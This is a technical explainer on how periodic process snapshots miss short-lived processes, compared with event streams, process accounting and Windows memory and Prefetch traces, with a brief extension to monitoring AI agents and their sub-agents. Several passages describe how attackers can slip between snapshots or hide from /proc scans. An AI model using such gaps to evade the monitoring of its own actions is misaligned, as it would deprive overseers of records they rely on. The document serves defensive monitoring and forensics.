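# Event streams and periodic snapshots for recording short-lived processes and AI agents

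## Processes, snapshots and event records

A process is one running copy of a program. Every process has its own memory, a number (the process ID, or PID) and a parent, which is the process that started it. If two people open the same text editor on one machine, they are running two processes. A single typed command can start half a dozen processes, most of which end within a fraction of a second.

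A record of which processes ran can help an administrator find out why a machine is slow or an investigator reconstruct a break-in. One way to make this record is to take periodic snapshots, each listing every process running at that moment. Another is to write an event record each time a process starts or ends. Snapshots are simple and use few resources, but they can miss whatever happens between them. Event records cover those gaps, but they produce far more data and some of it can be lost.

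### How a process starts and ends

On Linux, a running process creates a new one by calling fork, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to duplicate the calling process. The Linux manual's *fork(2)* page describes the new process, called the child, as an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of exceptions. The two that matter here are that the child has its own PID and that its parent field holds the PID of the process that called fork. Both processes then continue from the same point in the same program. Fork returns the child's PID to the parent and zero to the child, so the program can use the return value to choose what each process does next.

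A second copy of the same program is rarely useful, so the child usually calls exec, which loads a different program from disk and overwrites the caller's memory with it. Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau's *Interlude* (2021), a textbook chapter on process creation, states that exec transforms the process that calls it and does not create a new one. In their example, a program named p3 runs as PID 29383 and forks a child, 29384. The child then becomes wc, a word counter, and keeps PID 29384. A shell, the program that reads typed commands, runs each command in much the same way. It forks a child, the child calls exec, and the shell waits for the child to finish before printing the next prompt.

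"A process started" can refer to either the fork that created the process or its call to exec. These usually happen close together, but some processes never call exec after the fork, and others call it several times.

A process ends when its program finishes, when it asks to exit, or when a signal kills it. The kernel closes its open files, notifies the parent, and holds a small number, the exit status, for the parent to collect with a request named wait. Until the parent does so, the dead process is a "zombie", and the kernel keeps only its PID, its termination status and the resources it used, according to the Linux manual's *wait(2)* page. Any children still running pass to init, the process with PID 1, or to a nearer "subreaper", a process that has registered to adopt orphans, as the manual's *_exit(3)* page notes. This change of parent matters a good deal to anyone trying to work out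 later which process started which.

On Windows, a program calls CreateProcess to start a new process directly from a program file. The call returns a process ID and a handle (a reference that other functions accept). Microsoft's *Process Handles and Identifiers* says the ID is valid only until the process terminates. Microsoft's *ExitProcess function (processthreadsapi.h)* explains that when a process ends, an exit code replaces its "still active" status and any child processes keep running, but the system deletes the process object only when the last handle to it closes.

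### The process table

The kernel keeps an entry for every process in its process table. On Linux, other programs read these entries through /proc, a directory of virtual files. The Linux manual's *proc_pid_stat(5)* page documents 52 fields in the main status file for each process. They include the PID, the program's name (cut to 15 characters), the state (such as running, sleeping or zombie), the parent's PID, the processor time used so far, and the start time measured from boot. The full command line is in another file in the same directory. No field records the process's grandparent or an earlier parent that has died.

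The process table exists to run the machine, so an entry disappears soon after its process exits. A zombie still occupies a slot, and if the table fills, the kernel cannot create more processes. The kernel therefore frees the slot as soon as the parent has collected the exit status, which a shell waiting on a command does immediately. If a parent declares in advance that it will ignore notifications of its children's exits, the children never become zombies.

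When a parent process collects a dead child, the kernel preserves one trace of the child by adding its processor time to a running total in the parent's entry. That total is evidence that children existed and did work, but it doesn't include their number or names.

### Snapshots and event streams

A snapshot is a list of everything running at one moment. The standard tool for making one is ps, which reads /proc and prints what it finds there. The Linux manual's *ps(1)* page describes its function as "report a snapshot of the current processes." Without options, ps prints only the user's own processes on the current terminal, so a full snapshot needs an option such as -e. Another tool, top, repeats the listing every few seconds, while a company's scheduled inventory scan might repeat it every hour or every day. The snapshot interval, T, is the time between two consecutive snapshots. The lifetime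 of a process, L, is the time between its start and its end.

An event stream is a continuous, ordered flow of records from their source to where they are stored. For processes, it consists of a creation event when each process starts and an exit event when it ends. The collector is the program that receives the records and writes or forwards them.

Some tools can record both snapshots and events. osquery, an open-source program that presents the state of a computer as database tables, can query the current processes on a schedule. It can also record program executions in near real time in a table named process_events. According to its documentation, recording executions this way may slow the machine and will greatly increase the number of log entries. The security firm Trail of Bits interviewed osquery users and reported in *What are the current pain points of osquery?* (2017) that scheduled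 queries can miss events that occur between them.

Suppose a Linux machine takes snapshots at 0, 60 and 120 seconds (T = 60 seconds), and five processes start in that time.

| Process | Started by | Starts | Exits | In snapshot at 60 s? | In snapshot at 120 s? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | init | 5 s | still running at 120 s | yes, parent init | yes, parent init |
| B | A | 10 s | 95 s | yes, parent A | no |
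| C | B | 20 s | 23 s | no | no |
| D | C | 22 s | still running at 120 s | yes, parent init | yes, parent init |
| E | D | 70 s | 71 s | no | no |

The snapshots contain three of the five processes. C and E appear in neither list because they started and exited between snapshots. A complete event stream over the same two minutes has eight records: five creation events and three exit events (C at 23 seconds, E at 71 and B at 95).

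For the processes they capture, the snapshots date the start more precisely than the exit. Each entry in the process table includes a start time, so the snapshot at 60 seconds shows that B started at second 10, but B could have exited at any point between 60 and 120 seconds.

Snapshots can catch a short-lived process if the timing is right. A 30-second process that starts at second 40 appears in the list taken at second 60, but one that starts at second 10 falls between snapshots and is missed. Only a process that lives at least as long as the snapshot interval T is certain to appear. For shorter processes, the chance of a miss depends on how the lifetime L compares with T.

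The entry for D is misleading. C started D but exited a second later, so the kernel reassigned D to init, and both snapshots list init as its parent. Nothing in the snapshots shows this reassignment, so anyone reading them would take D for a sibling of A rather than a process started by C.

### Gregg's missing processor time

Performance engineers have known about this gap for a long time. In *execsnoop For Linux*, Brendan Gregg (2014) wrote that whenever he could not immediately explain processor use, he wondered whether short-lived processes were to blame. Tools like top miss a process that starts and exits between two readings, even though it adds to the machine's total processor use. To find such processes, Gregg used execsnoop, which he had run for years on other systems and had just ported to Linux. It prints a line with the PID, the parent's PID and the command each time a process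 calls exec.

Debian's *Demonstrations of execsnoop, the Linux ftrace version*, the file of examples packaged with the tool, describes a case on a server with two processors. File names in the output are dated 15 December 2014, some months after Gregg's post. On this server, top showed total use of about 50 percent, equivalent to one fully busy processor, and vmstat confirmed the total. The busiest process top listed, ec2rotatelogs, was using only 3 percent, and nothing in the list could account for nearly a whole processor's worth of use.

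With execsnoop running, the screen filled too fast to read. The same two commands appeared over and over: a shell, then lsof (a utility that lists open files), checking one log file after another. Each lsof was a child of the shell on the line above it, and each shell was a child of PID 7225, which was ec2rotatelogs. That process had been at the top of the list all along, but it looked harmless because the 3 percent didn't include the work of its children.

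The Linux manual describes a ps option that adds the processor time of dead children to the parent's line, and recommends it for a parent that "repeatedly forks off short-lived children to do work". A snapshot taken with that option might have made ec2rotatelogs stand out. It could not have recovered the lsof commands or the files they were checking, which explain the behaviour.

Another example in Gregg's post is more relevant to security investigations. With timestamps switched on, execsnoop logged eight commands within 46 milliseconds and then nothing for almost four minutes. One of the eight was curl, a program that fetches web addresses, requesting network details from a numeric address. Gregg asked, "Why is my system running curl on that address?" The path in the request suggests that a cloud server was harmlessly looking up its own settings. A snapshot once a minute would very probably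 have missed the whole burst, including the curl request.

Later versions of the tool use newer and safer ways of observing the kernel, but they address the same problem. Gregg (2018), in *execsnoop.bt(8)*, still recommends it for "a flood of short-lived processes" that top does not readily show. According to the manual page, that version logs the attempt to run a program without checking the result, so a program in the log may not have run.

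### Why one missing parent matters

Gregg could trace the lsof processes to ec2rotatelogs because he could follow parent PIDs from lsof to the shell and from the shell to PID 7225. A process's lineage is this chain of parents, back to the process that started it. If the log had not included the shells, each lsof's parent PID would have referred to a process that no longer existed, and Gregg could only have guessed at the link to ec2rotatelogs.

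Security researchers usually draw these links as a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and other objects and whose edges are events. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, represents each event as a quadruple ⟨subject, object, time, operation⟩. An investigator who finds something suspicious, such as an unfamiliar file, traces the graph backward through everything that causally affected it to find the point of entry, then forward from there to find the extent of the damage. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), which reconstructs attacks from kernel records, defines parent-child creation as a separate relation in the graph. It also reports that activity during an attack tends to concentrate around a few "master processes" that drive the rest.

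All of this depends on the edges being recorded. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) warns that missing events "could sever connections" and so hide an important flow of information. That warning covers provenance in general, where several routes may link two objects and losing one can leave them connected. Lineage is more fragile because a process has exactly one creator, so there is no second route.

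Suppose that D wrote the suspicious file in the example above. With the full event stream, the investigator can trace D back to C, B and then A. With the snapshots alone, the trail goes from D to init and stops, because no snapshot recorded C, which lived for three seconds. E and anything else that D starts are also cut off from A. A forward search from A fails too. It reaches B and finds nothing more, so A looks less important than it was.

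On Linux, a shared session number might still link D to A, because child processes inherit the number from their parents. That link is lost if D opened its own session, as background programs often do. An event stream that has lost C's records also retains more information than a snapshot, because D's creation event still contains C's PID. The investigator then knows that a parent existed but not what it was. Gregg's log of the command "man ls" has a similar gap. It includes a program named locale whose parent, PID 20183, is not listed. The parent probably forked and never called exec, so execsnoop did not log it.

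The same question now arises for AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop and equips with tools. An agent can start other agents to share out a task, and one of these may run for only seconds. A periodic list of active agents can miss such a run, just as the snapshots missed C, and so lose the link between a harmful action and what triggered it.

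## What a periodic process listing misses

The snapshots in the example above missed process C, which was likely because it ran for only three seconds and the snapshots were one minute apart. Calculating how likely requires assuming that each snapshot records a single instant, which is only roughly true.

### How a listing is made

Each running process has a directory in /proc whose name is its PID. ps asks the kernel for these directories, then opens, reads and closes the files it needs in each one. In *task_diag*, a proposal for a faster interface, Vagin (2016) counted at least three requests to the kernel per process. On Vagin's test machine, ps took 1.6 seconds to list about 50,000 processes. Another developer who tried the proposal needed 32 seconds to read /proc on a busy machine with more than 80,000 tasks (processes and the threads of execution inside them).

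The processes table in osquery has the same limitation, because osquery fills it only when a query reads it. A query will hardly ever include a process like ps that runs for a fraction of a moment, as the formula below shows. The osquery documentation calls this way of collecting data "lossy" but overstates the problem by saying that a query will never include such a process.

The kernel lists processes in ascending order of PID. Before it did so, ps could omit processes that had been running the whole time, according to the Linux kernel's *[PATCH] proc*, which fixed the problem. The kernel now guarantees that a process will appear if it exists throughout the reading, but one that starts or ends during the reading may not. Biederman (2006), in *Re*, an email about the same problem, pointed out that the scan can pick up a new process only if it has a higher PID.

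Suppose a scan reads PID 300, which then exits, and PID 40,000 starts before the scan reaches that number. The finished list contains both, although they never ran at the same time. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-1121*, a notice about a flaw that lets programs hide from process-listing tools, states that /proc is "unable to offer snapshot semantics". An accurate list for a single instant would require stopping the processes first. The Linux kernel documentation recommends this for getting precise results from a related file, which lists a process's children and may otherwise skip some.

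If each scan takes about as long as the last, a slow scan still reaches any given PID about once every T, so its slowness has little effect on the estimate of how many processes a poller misses.

### The chance of catching a process

Suppose a process lives for exactly L and starts at a random moment, unrelated to the snapshot schedule. Let u be the time from its start to the next snapshot. Because the start is random, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The snapshot catches the process if it is still running at that point, which means that u is no greater than L. If L is shorter than T, the probability of this is L/T. If L is at least T, it always happens. So:

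P(caught at least once) = min(1, L/T)

With a snapshot every 60 seconds, a process that lives for 50 milliseconds has a 0.05/60, or 1 in 1,200, chance of being recorded. Process C, which lived for three seconds, had a 5 percent chance. Catching the 50-millisecond process every time requires a snapshot interval T of 50 milliseconds or less, which means at least 20 listings a second.

Lifetimes usually vary, so the general formula takes an average over all the processes that start:

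P = E[min(L, T)] / T

E[...] is the average. The formula caps each lifetime at T because a process that runs longer than T is already certain to appear.

A simple model for varied lifetimes is the exponential distribution, in which a running process is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has already run. If the mean lifetime is m, the share of processes still running after a time t is exp(−t/m). Integrating that share from 0 to T gives the average of min(L, T), which is m(1 − exp(−T/m)). Dividing by T gives:

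P = (m/T)(1 − exp(−T/m))

| Lifetime (exact or mean) | Chance at T = 60 s, all lifetimes equal | Chance at T = 60 s, exponential lifetimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ms | 0.083% | 0.083% |
| 3 s | 5% | 5% |
| 30 s | 50% | 43% |
| 60 s | 100% | 63% |
| 10 min | 100% | 95% |

The two columns agree for short lifetimes and differ more as the mean approaches T. For a given mean, variation in lifetime can only lower the chance of capture, because running time beyond T belongs to processes that were already certain to appear. If 99 processes live for 50 milliseconds and one lives for five minutes, the mean is about three seconds, which suggests a capture rate of 5 percent. The true rate is 1.1 percent, nearly all of it from the one long process. Average lifetime is therefore a poor basis for estimating coverage on a machine that runs many short commands alongside a few services.

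### How the formula compares with measurements

In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) measured the capture rate. ExecWeave records the activity of AI agents and the programs they start on a machine, and one of its collectors polls. In each run, a test program waited for a random time and then started a short-lived child, while a separate record held the child's PID and how long it lasted. Wong and Chen ran each combination of child duration and polling interval 30 times. The third column below shows the capture rate predicted by L/T.

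| Median child duration | Polling interval | Predicted | Caught, of 30 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 18 (60%) |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0 (0%) |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 72% | 17 (57%) |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 21 (70%) |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 13 (43%) |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 30 (100%) |

With only 30 runs per row, the differences in all but the first row could be chance. In the first row, the collector did worse than the formula predicts. Wong and Chen warn that scheduling delays can make the real gap between polls longer than the configured one, and a gap of 27 milliseconds instead of 20 would account for the result. The measured duration also runs from when the parent launches the child until the parent finishes waiting for it, which is probably somewhat longer than the child was visible.

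The same arithmetic applies to anything temporary that a program checks for at intervals. Carrillo and Mallona (2025), in *denet, a lightweight command-line tool for process monitoring in bioinformatics benchmarking*, tested how often samplers catch a brief spike in memory use. One was the sampler in Snakemake, a program that runs scientific workflows. It checks each job every half second at first, but after about 15 seconds the interval grows to 30 seconds. At that interval, it caught a 5-second spike in two of eight repetitions, a 15-second spike in five and a 60-second spike in all eight. The formula predicts 17, 50 and 100 percent. The longer interval saves work on long jobs, but the sampler will probably miss a short process that starts late.

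Khan (2026), in *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes*, reports a case from Kubernetes, a system that runs software in groups of containers called pods. Prometheus, a monitoring tool, was collecting data every 15 seconds and recorded nothing about a pod that lived for six seconds between two readings. Khan describes such pods as "structurally invisible" to polling. This is true of pods that start and end between two readings, but a six-second pod that starts at a random time has a 40 percent chance of being alive during a reading. As Khan notes, shortening the interval only reduces how long a pod can live without being recorded.

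### The bias toward long-lived processes

Snapshots also misrepresent the mix of processes a machine runs, because the average number of processes of one kind in a snapshot equals the rate at which they start multiplied by their average lifetime.

Suppose a machine starts 1,000 processes every hour that run for 0.1 seconds each, while 10 others run for the whole hour. The short ones add up to 100 seconds of running time in 3,600, so a snapshot contains 0.03 of them on average, along with all 10 of the long ones. The short processes are therefore 99 percent of the processes that ran but only about 0.3 percent of the entries in the snapshots.

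Statisticians call this length bias. The average process in the list runs for almost an hour, but the average over all 1,010 processes is 36 seconds, and 1,000 of them last only 0.1 seconds. Taking more snapshots does not remove the bias. One snapshot a minute for an hour would produce 600 entries for the 10 long-running processes and, on average, fewer than two in total for the 1,000 short ones.

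This weighting by duration suits some purposes. A sampling profiler interrupts a program at regular intervals and records which function is running. As *Software Performance Analysis* explains, the chance of catching a function is proportional to the time the program spends in it, so the samples show where the time goes. Snapshots are likewise a reasonable guide to what occupies a machine. But the weighting doesn't suit an investigator, for whom a 50-millisecond command that copies a password file matters more than a database that has been running for a year.

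### Which parents disappear

A snapshot captures the link between a parent process and its child only if both are running when the scan reaches them. The chance of capturing it therefore depends on how long the two run at the same time.

A shell that waits for a command outlives it, so a snapshot that includes the command will also include the shell. If every ancestor waits like this, a single snapshot that includes the last process is enough to recover the whole chain. Commands that someone types usually run this way, so snapshots record lineage better than you would expect from their capture rate.

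The difficulty comes from parents that exit early, such as a program that starts a background service and then ends. In the earlier example, C ran for three seconds and started D one second before exiting. A snapshot every minute had a 5 percent chance of recording C at all, and a 1 in 60 chance of recording it as D's parent. A snapshot in C's first two seconds would have shown C under B, and the next would have shown D under init, with nothing to connect C and D. D ran for longer than T and was certain to appear, so by far the most likely record is the misleading one in the table.

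A missed process can also lead software to match a command to the wrong process. ExecWeave has an optional feature that tries to match each of an AI agent's shell commands to a process, and it makes a match only if it finds exactly one candidate. In one test, Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left a similar one. The software could then match the command to the similar process, because nothing in the record showed that a better candidate had existed. A short-lived command that starts and ends between two polls would leave the same kind of gap.

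### The cost of polling faster

Halving T doubles the number of listings and, for very short processes, the chance of catching them. Vagin reports that ps took 1.6 seconds to list the processes on a machine with 50,000 of them, or about 32 microseconds per process. If that scales linearly, a listing on a machine with 300 processes would take about 10 milliseconds. Catching every process that lasts 50 milliseconds or more would take 20 listings a second, which would keep one processor about 20% busy continuously. On the machine with 50,000 processes, ps is far too slow for that rate. Vagin's proposed interface cut the listing time to 0.15 seconds, which is still three times too long.

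Following a single program and its descendants adds less overhead. In their tests, Carrillo and Mallona's own tool, denet, checks a job and its children every 50 milliseconds at first, slowing to every half second after ten seconds. On a genomics workflow that took about half an hour, it added 0.3 to 0.4 percent to the running time.

Wong and Chen's results for ExecWeave are much less encouraging. Its collector also follows one program's descendants, but it watches files and network connections as well. It added a median of 62 percent to the running time of a job of about four seconds, 85 percent to one of 1.3 seconds and 409 percent to one of less than a tenth of a second. The difference from denet's results comes partly from the length of the jobs. denet added between 0.1 and 0.45 seconds to the short steps of the workflow, and ExecWeave's collector added about 0.4 seconds to the shortest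 job. A delay of that size is negligible in a half-hour job but can multiply the running time of a brief command. But ExecWeave's overhead also grows as a job runs, since the longest job took 2.6 seconds more.

Polling many short jobs at once can also slow the machine down and still miss every reading. Carrillo and Mallona started 200 jobs of 1.6 seconds each on 32 processor cores. The batch took 30.5 seconds with Snakemake's usual sampler, which recorded peak memory for none of the jobs. When they replaced it with denet, a more efficient poller, the batch took 18.5 seconds and all 200 jobs had a reading.

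### Polling when a file changes

A program can poll when a process has probably just started, instead of polling constantly. pspy, a tool that shows other users' commands without administrator privileges, does this with inotify, a Linux feature that notifies a program when files are opened or changed. Breuker explains in *pspy*, a forum post announcing the tool, that it watches /usr in particular because many processes access that directory when they start. A notification from /usr triggers a scan of /proc. Breuker wrote the tool to find hidden scheduled jobs on practice machines for security training.

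With this method, catching a short-lived process depends on how quickly the scan follows the notification. If a 50-millisecond process triggers a scan after 5 milliseconds, the scan will probably catch it, whereas a snapshot every minute would miss it 1,199 times in 1,200. Breuker says only that pspy can catch "many short-lived processes". It can miss a process that ends before the scan reaches it, comes from a directory pspy isn't watching, or is a fork that never calls exec and opens no file. On a busy machine, frequent file activity would also trigger frequent scans and bring back the overhead of fast polling.

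### Random snapshot times

The L/T formula assumes that processes start at times unrelated to the snapshots, but scheduled jobs can break that assumption. If a three-second job starts at the beginning of every minute, a poller that runs one second past each minute will always catch it, while one that runs 30 seconds past never will. Carrillo and Mallona observed a similar effect with Snakemake's sampler. It caught a quarter-second memory spike in all eight repetitions when the spike always came one second into the job, and in four of eight when the spike's start was random.

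An attacker can exploit a regular snapshot schedule. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that with snapshot-based methods, an attacker may carry out critical steps between two snapshots and leave no evidence. With one snapshot per minute, a program that runs for 59 seconds could go unrecorded if it started right after a snapshot.

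Random snapshot times remove this advantage. If each minute's snapshot comes at a random second within that minute, a three-second program has about a 5 percent chance of appearing, regardless of when it starts. A three-second job that runs every minute has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in an hour.

Random intervals don't improve the overall capture rate, though. At an average of one snapshot per T, a process of length L with a random start appears in L/T snapshots on average, however they are spaced. With even spacing, a process shorter than T appears in at most one snapshot, so every hit is a different process. With random spacing, some hits are repeats of a process that an earlier snapshot already caught. If the gaps between snapshots follow an exponential distribution, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − exp(−L/T). For a three-second process at an average interval of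 60 seconds, this is 4.9 percent, compared with 5 percent for even spacing. For a 60-second process, it is 63 percent, compared with 100 percent.

Staggering the schedule across machines also makes it more likely that at least one snapshot catches a short job that runs on all of them. If the same three-second job starts on 100 machines at midnight and they all take their snapshots at 30 seconds past the minute, all of them miss it. If the snapshots are spread at random over the minute, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one machine catches the job. Elastic, whose software manages osquery on many computers, recommends a setting named "splay" for deployments with more than about 100 installations, because otherwise they all run their queries at the same moment.

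Scanning at random times does not help against a program that can detect a scan in progress, and the flaw described in Red Hat's notice let such a program evade scans reliably. Red Hat still rated the flaw's impact as low because an attacker could achieve similar results without it. For security purposes, Red Hat recommends the Linux audit system, which records events, over any tool that monitors /proc.

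### Counting the missing processes

The kernel counts every process it creates, however short-lived. The "processes" line in /proc/stat gives the total since boot, so a poller that reads it with each snapshot can calculate how many processes were created in between.

In the earlier example, the count would have risen by four in the first minute, for A, B, C and D, but the snapshot at 60 seconds contains only three of them. In the second minute, the count would have risen by one, for E, but the snapshot at 120 seconds contains no new processes. The poller must also subtract the processes it creates itself, such as each run of ps, from the increase in the count.

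Threads complicate the subtraction. The Linux man-pages' *proc_stat* (2024) describes the count as "Number of forks since boot", which suggests that it covers only processes, but the kernel documentation says that it includes threads. Gedminas (2001) agrees with the documentation in *Re*, an email reporting a search of the kernel source code at the time. The count rises with every successful call to fork, vfork or clone, and programs use clone to create threads. If A had started eight threads in the first minute, the count would have risen by 12, and someone who assumed that it covered only processes would conclude that the snapshot had missed nine. A poller can subtract the threads that are still running, but not those that have already ended, so the result is an upper limit on the number of missed processes. It may also be slightly off, because the Linux kernel's *linux/include/linux/sched/stat.h*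 warns that programs read this counter without locking and can rely on it only "in narrow circumstances".

The counter can still give a sense of scale. A sample of /proc/stat in the kernel documentation shows a count of 746,787,147. The processor times in the same sample suggest that the machine had been running for about 75 days, so it created roughly 114 processes and threads per second on average. At that rate, it would create nearly 7,000 between two snapshots a minute apart. The counter doesn't record the name, PID or parent of any of them.

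## Records written at exit and traces found afterwards

Other evidence can sometimes identify processes that snapshots missed, even without a recorded creation event. The kernel can write a record as each process ends, and an ended process may leave traces in memory or on disk.

### Process accounting

Process accounting is a kernel feature that adds a short record to a file whenever a process ends. It originated on BSD, an early version of Unix, and on Linux an administrator must switch it on. According to the Linux man-pages' *acct(5)*, each record contains the command name, the user and group, the terminal, the start time, the elapsed time, the processor time and the exit status. Flags indicate whether the process used superuser privileges, whether a signal killed it, and whether it forked without calling exec. A newer format, version 3, adds the PID and the parent's PID.

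Process accounting writes a record for a process that lives five milliseconds, just as it does for one that lives a day. It would also have recorded the parent missing from Gregg's log of "man ls", with a flag showing whether that parent ever called exec.

The records take little space, at 64 bytes each in version 3. At the kernel documentation's sample rate of 114 new processes and threads per second, they would take at most 630 MB a day, and less if some of the 114 are threads, which don't get records of their own.

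The main thing missing from exit records is the command's arguments, so a record of curl does not include the address it fetched. The command name has at most 16 characters and no directory, so a malicious program named ls in a temporary folder looks the same as the real ls. If a process called exec several times, the record keeps only the last name. Start times are in whole seconds, which is too coarse to order the eight commands in Gregg's 46-millisecond burst.

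On the example machine with processes A to E, the accounting file would contain three records after two minutes:

| Record written at | Command | Parent | Started | Ran for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 s | C | B | 20 s | 3 s |
| 71 s | E | D | 70 s | 1 s |
| 95 s | B | A | 10 s | 85 s |

The exit records include C and E, which both snapshots missed. A and D are absent because they are still running, but the snapshot at 120 seconds lists them, so the two sources together cover all five processes.

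Exit records still don't show that C started D. The kernel fills in the parent's PID when a process ends, and D's parent has been init since second 23. D's record will therefore list init as its parent, whenever D exits. An investigator could work out that C was running when D started, but A and B were running then too.

The kernel writes an accounting record only when a process exits, so an intruder's program that runs for months has no record until it ends. If the machine crashes, the kernel never writes records for the processes that were running. A crash at 120 seconds would lose the records of A and D. According to Arch Linux's *ATOPACCTD(8)*, the kernel also stops writing when free disk space falls below 2 percent and resumes at 4 percent, so processes that end in the meantime leave no record. Unlike exit events that a live stream has already sent elsewhere, accounting records stay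 on the machine, where an intruder with administrator privileges can delete them.

### How atop shows processes that have ended

atop is a system monitor similar to top, but it combines snapshots with accounting. At the end of each interval, ten seconds by default, it lists the running processes and then reads the records of those that ended since the last sample. On Gregg's server, it would have listed the lsof and shell processes that top missed, though not the log files they were checking.

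linuxmanpag.es' *atop(1)* describes several limits. Without root privileges, atop shows no ended processes and displays the message "no procacct" instead. To save memory, it reads at most 50 MiB of process information per interval, or about 70,000 ended processes, and skips the rest. At the default interval, that allows 7,000 per second. With a ten-minute interval it allows only 117, barely more than the average rate on the kernel documentation's sample machine.

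atop doesn't preserve the accounting file either. If it is the only program using the file, it empties it once the size passes 200 MiB. Anyone who wants a history has to tell atop to save its samples to a log.

### Structures left in memory

The Windows kernel keeps a structure named _EPROCESS for each process, containing its name, PID, parent PID and creation time. The kernel links the structures of running processes into a list. When a process ends, the kernel adds an exit time to its structure, takes the structure off the list and frees its memory. Freeing the memory does not erase it, so the contents remain until the kernel reuses the space.

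An investigator can copy the machine's whole memory to a file, called a memory image, and search it for these remains. In Volatility, an open-source program for analysing such images, the pslist command follows the list's links from one structure to the next and lists running processes much as ps does. The psscan command ignores the links and searches memory for the tag "Proc" that Windows places just before each structure. The Volatility Foundation's *Source code for volatility3.plugins.windows.psscan* (2019) shows that the command's output includes creation and exit times.

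*Searching for processes and threads in Microsoft Windows memory dumps* (Schuster, 2006) gives detailed rules for recognising the structures. For example, each must begin at a multiple of 8 bytes (32 on Windows 2000), and the address of the process's page directory must be a multiple of 4,096. Searching test images with these rules turned up every process that Microsoft's debugger listed, along with others that had ended. In an image from a public forensics challenge, the search also turned up a record of a process that had started on 3 June 2005, although the machine had booted on 5 June. The record was still present in a second image, taken after another reboot.

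These remains can preserve lineage better than Linux accounting does. Windows does not assign orphaned processes a new parent, so a structure keeps the PID of the process's original parent. But Windows reuses PIDs, so an investigator has to check that the supposed parent started before the child.

How long a structure lasts depends on what the machine does next. In *The impact of Microsoft Windows pool allocation strategies on memory forensics*, Schuster (2008) started 100 copies of a small program on a Windows XP virtual machine, ended them all, and took memory images at intervals. The first image, taken as the last copy ended, contained 97 structures. After five minutes there were 93, and after 24 hours there were 90. In a second run with more file activity, 88 remained after 24 hours. These results were close to the best case for survival, because Schuster had switched off unneeded services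 and the machine was almost idle.

Schuster had begun the research after he used a small program to hide a process and found the hidden process in the memory image, but not the program that hid it. The cause was the way Windows reuses memory, although Schuster had suspected that the program erased its own traces. When Windows needs space for a new structure, it takes the most recently freed block of the right size. In a test, three processes ran and ended, and a fourth then took exactly the place of the last one to end.

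A new process therefore tends to overwrite the structure left in memory by the process that ended just before it. On a busy machine, traces of a command that finished a moment ago may disappear at once while those of a command from the previous day survive. An investigator who runs a series of diagnostic programs before copying the memory may destroy the most recent evidence. If a structure survives for a time R after exit, the capture probability is that of a process with lifetime L + R instead of L, but R can range from milliseconds to days.

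The command line is harder to recover, because Windows stores it in the process's own memory rather than in the kernel's structure. Schuster cites earlier tests in which most pages of such memory lasted less than five minutes after the process ended. *From RAM to revelation* (Fortuna, 2026) explains that Windows 10 also compresses some memory instead of moving it to disk, and that tools without support for the format skip the compressed parts. Fortuna warns that psscan may then miss half the process structures. That seems doubtful, since Windows keeps those structures in memory that it never moves out, but command lines aren't stored there and could be missed.

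A process found by psscan but not by pslist may have ended normally, as Fortuna (2017) noted in *Volatility, my own cheatsheet (Part 2)*, or it may be malware that removed itself from the list to hide. Fortuna's later statement that such a process is "almost certainly malicious" accounts only for the second case. The exit time helps to tell the two apart. A process with an exit time has probably simply ended, while one with running threads and no exit time deserves suspicion.

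### Prefetch and other Windows traces

Windows also records program starts on disk. It monitors how a program loads and saves the details in a Prefetch file so that the program starts faster next time. The file's name combines the program's name with a hash (a short code calculated from other data) of the program's location, as Skulkin explains in *Hunting For Attackers' Tactics And Techniques With Prefetch Files*, so two copies of a program in different folders have separate files. Each file contains the number of runs, recent run times, and the files and folders the program used as it loaded.

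Windows collects these details during the program's first ten seconds. In an example from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a program ran at 19:19:08 and Windows created its Prefetch file ten seconds later. The list of files covers only the start of a long-running program, but many short-lived programs finish within ten seconds, so the list can cover their whole run.

A Prefetch file is good evidence that a program with a certain name ran from a certain location, and it remains even if someone later deletes the program. It does not record the user, parent process, exit time or arguments. For some programs that host other code, however, Windows uses the arguments to compute the hash in the filename, so runs with different arguments can produce different files.

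The dates are also incomplete. Velociraptor's *Windows.Forensics.Prefetch*, the documentation for a forensic tool, says that a Windows 10 Prefetch file can date up to nine runs: the last eight, plus the first from the file's creation time. If a command ran 500 times, the other 491 runs are included in the total count but have no dates.

A Prefetch file's creation time may give the wrong date for a program's first run. Windows 7 and earlier kept at most 128 Prefetch files, and Windows 8 raised the limit to 1,024, according to Digital Investigator's *Evidence of Execution* (2026). If Windows deletes a program's file to make room and the program runs again, the new file's creation time reflects only the first run after the deletion.

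A missing Prefetch file is weak evidence that a program never ran. Windows enables Prefetch by default on workstations, but an administrator can turn it off, and intruders delete the files. SANS's *What is new in Windows application execution* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike routinely sees state-backed groups try to delete them, and that CCleaner, a popular cleaning tool, deletes them by default. CCleaner also clears UserAssist, a set of registry entries that count the programs each user opens from the desktop. UserAssist can show which user ran a program, which Prefetch does not record, but it omits commands that another program started in the background.

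### Inferring causes from changed files

A process that left no record of itself may still have changed a file. *Cost-effective Attack Forensics by Recording and Correlating File System Changes* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents ARTISAN, a system that reconstructs attacks from such changes. It is designed mainly for smart-home hubs and similar devices, which have little room for event logs.

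ARTISAN takes a ZFS snapshot of the file system once a minute. Each snapshot stores only what has changed since the previous one. During an investigation, ARTISAN compares consecutive snapshots and extracts details from each changed file, such as network addresses, permissions and the names of files that its code reads or writes. It then links the files using a set of rules. For instance, if a script contains a command to write to another file, ARTISAN adds a link from the script to that file. It also links files that share content, and gives the link more weight when that content is rare elsewhere. Starting from a suspicious file, it follows the links and keeps the files with the strongest connections.

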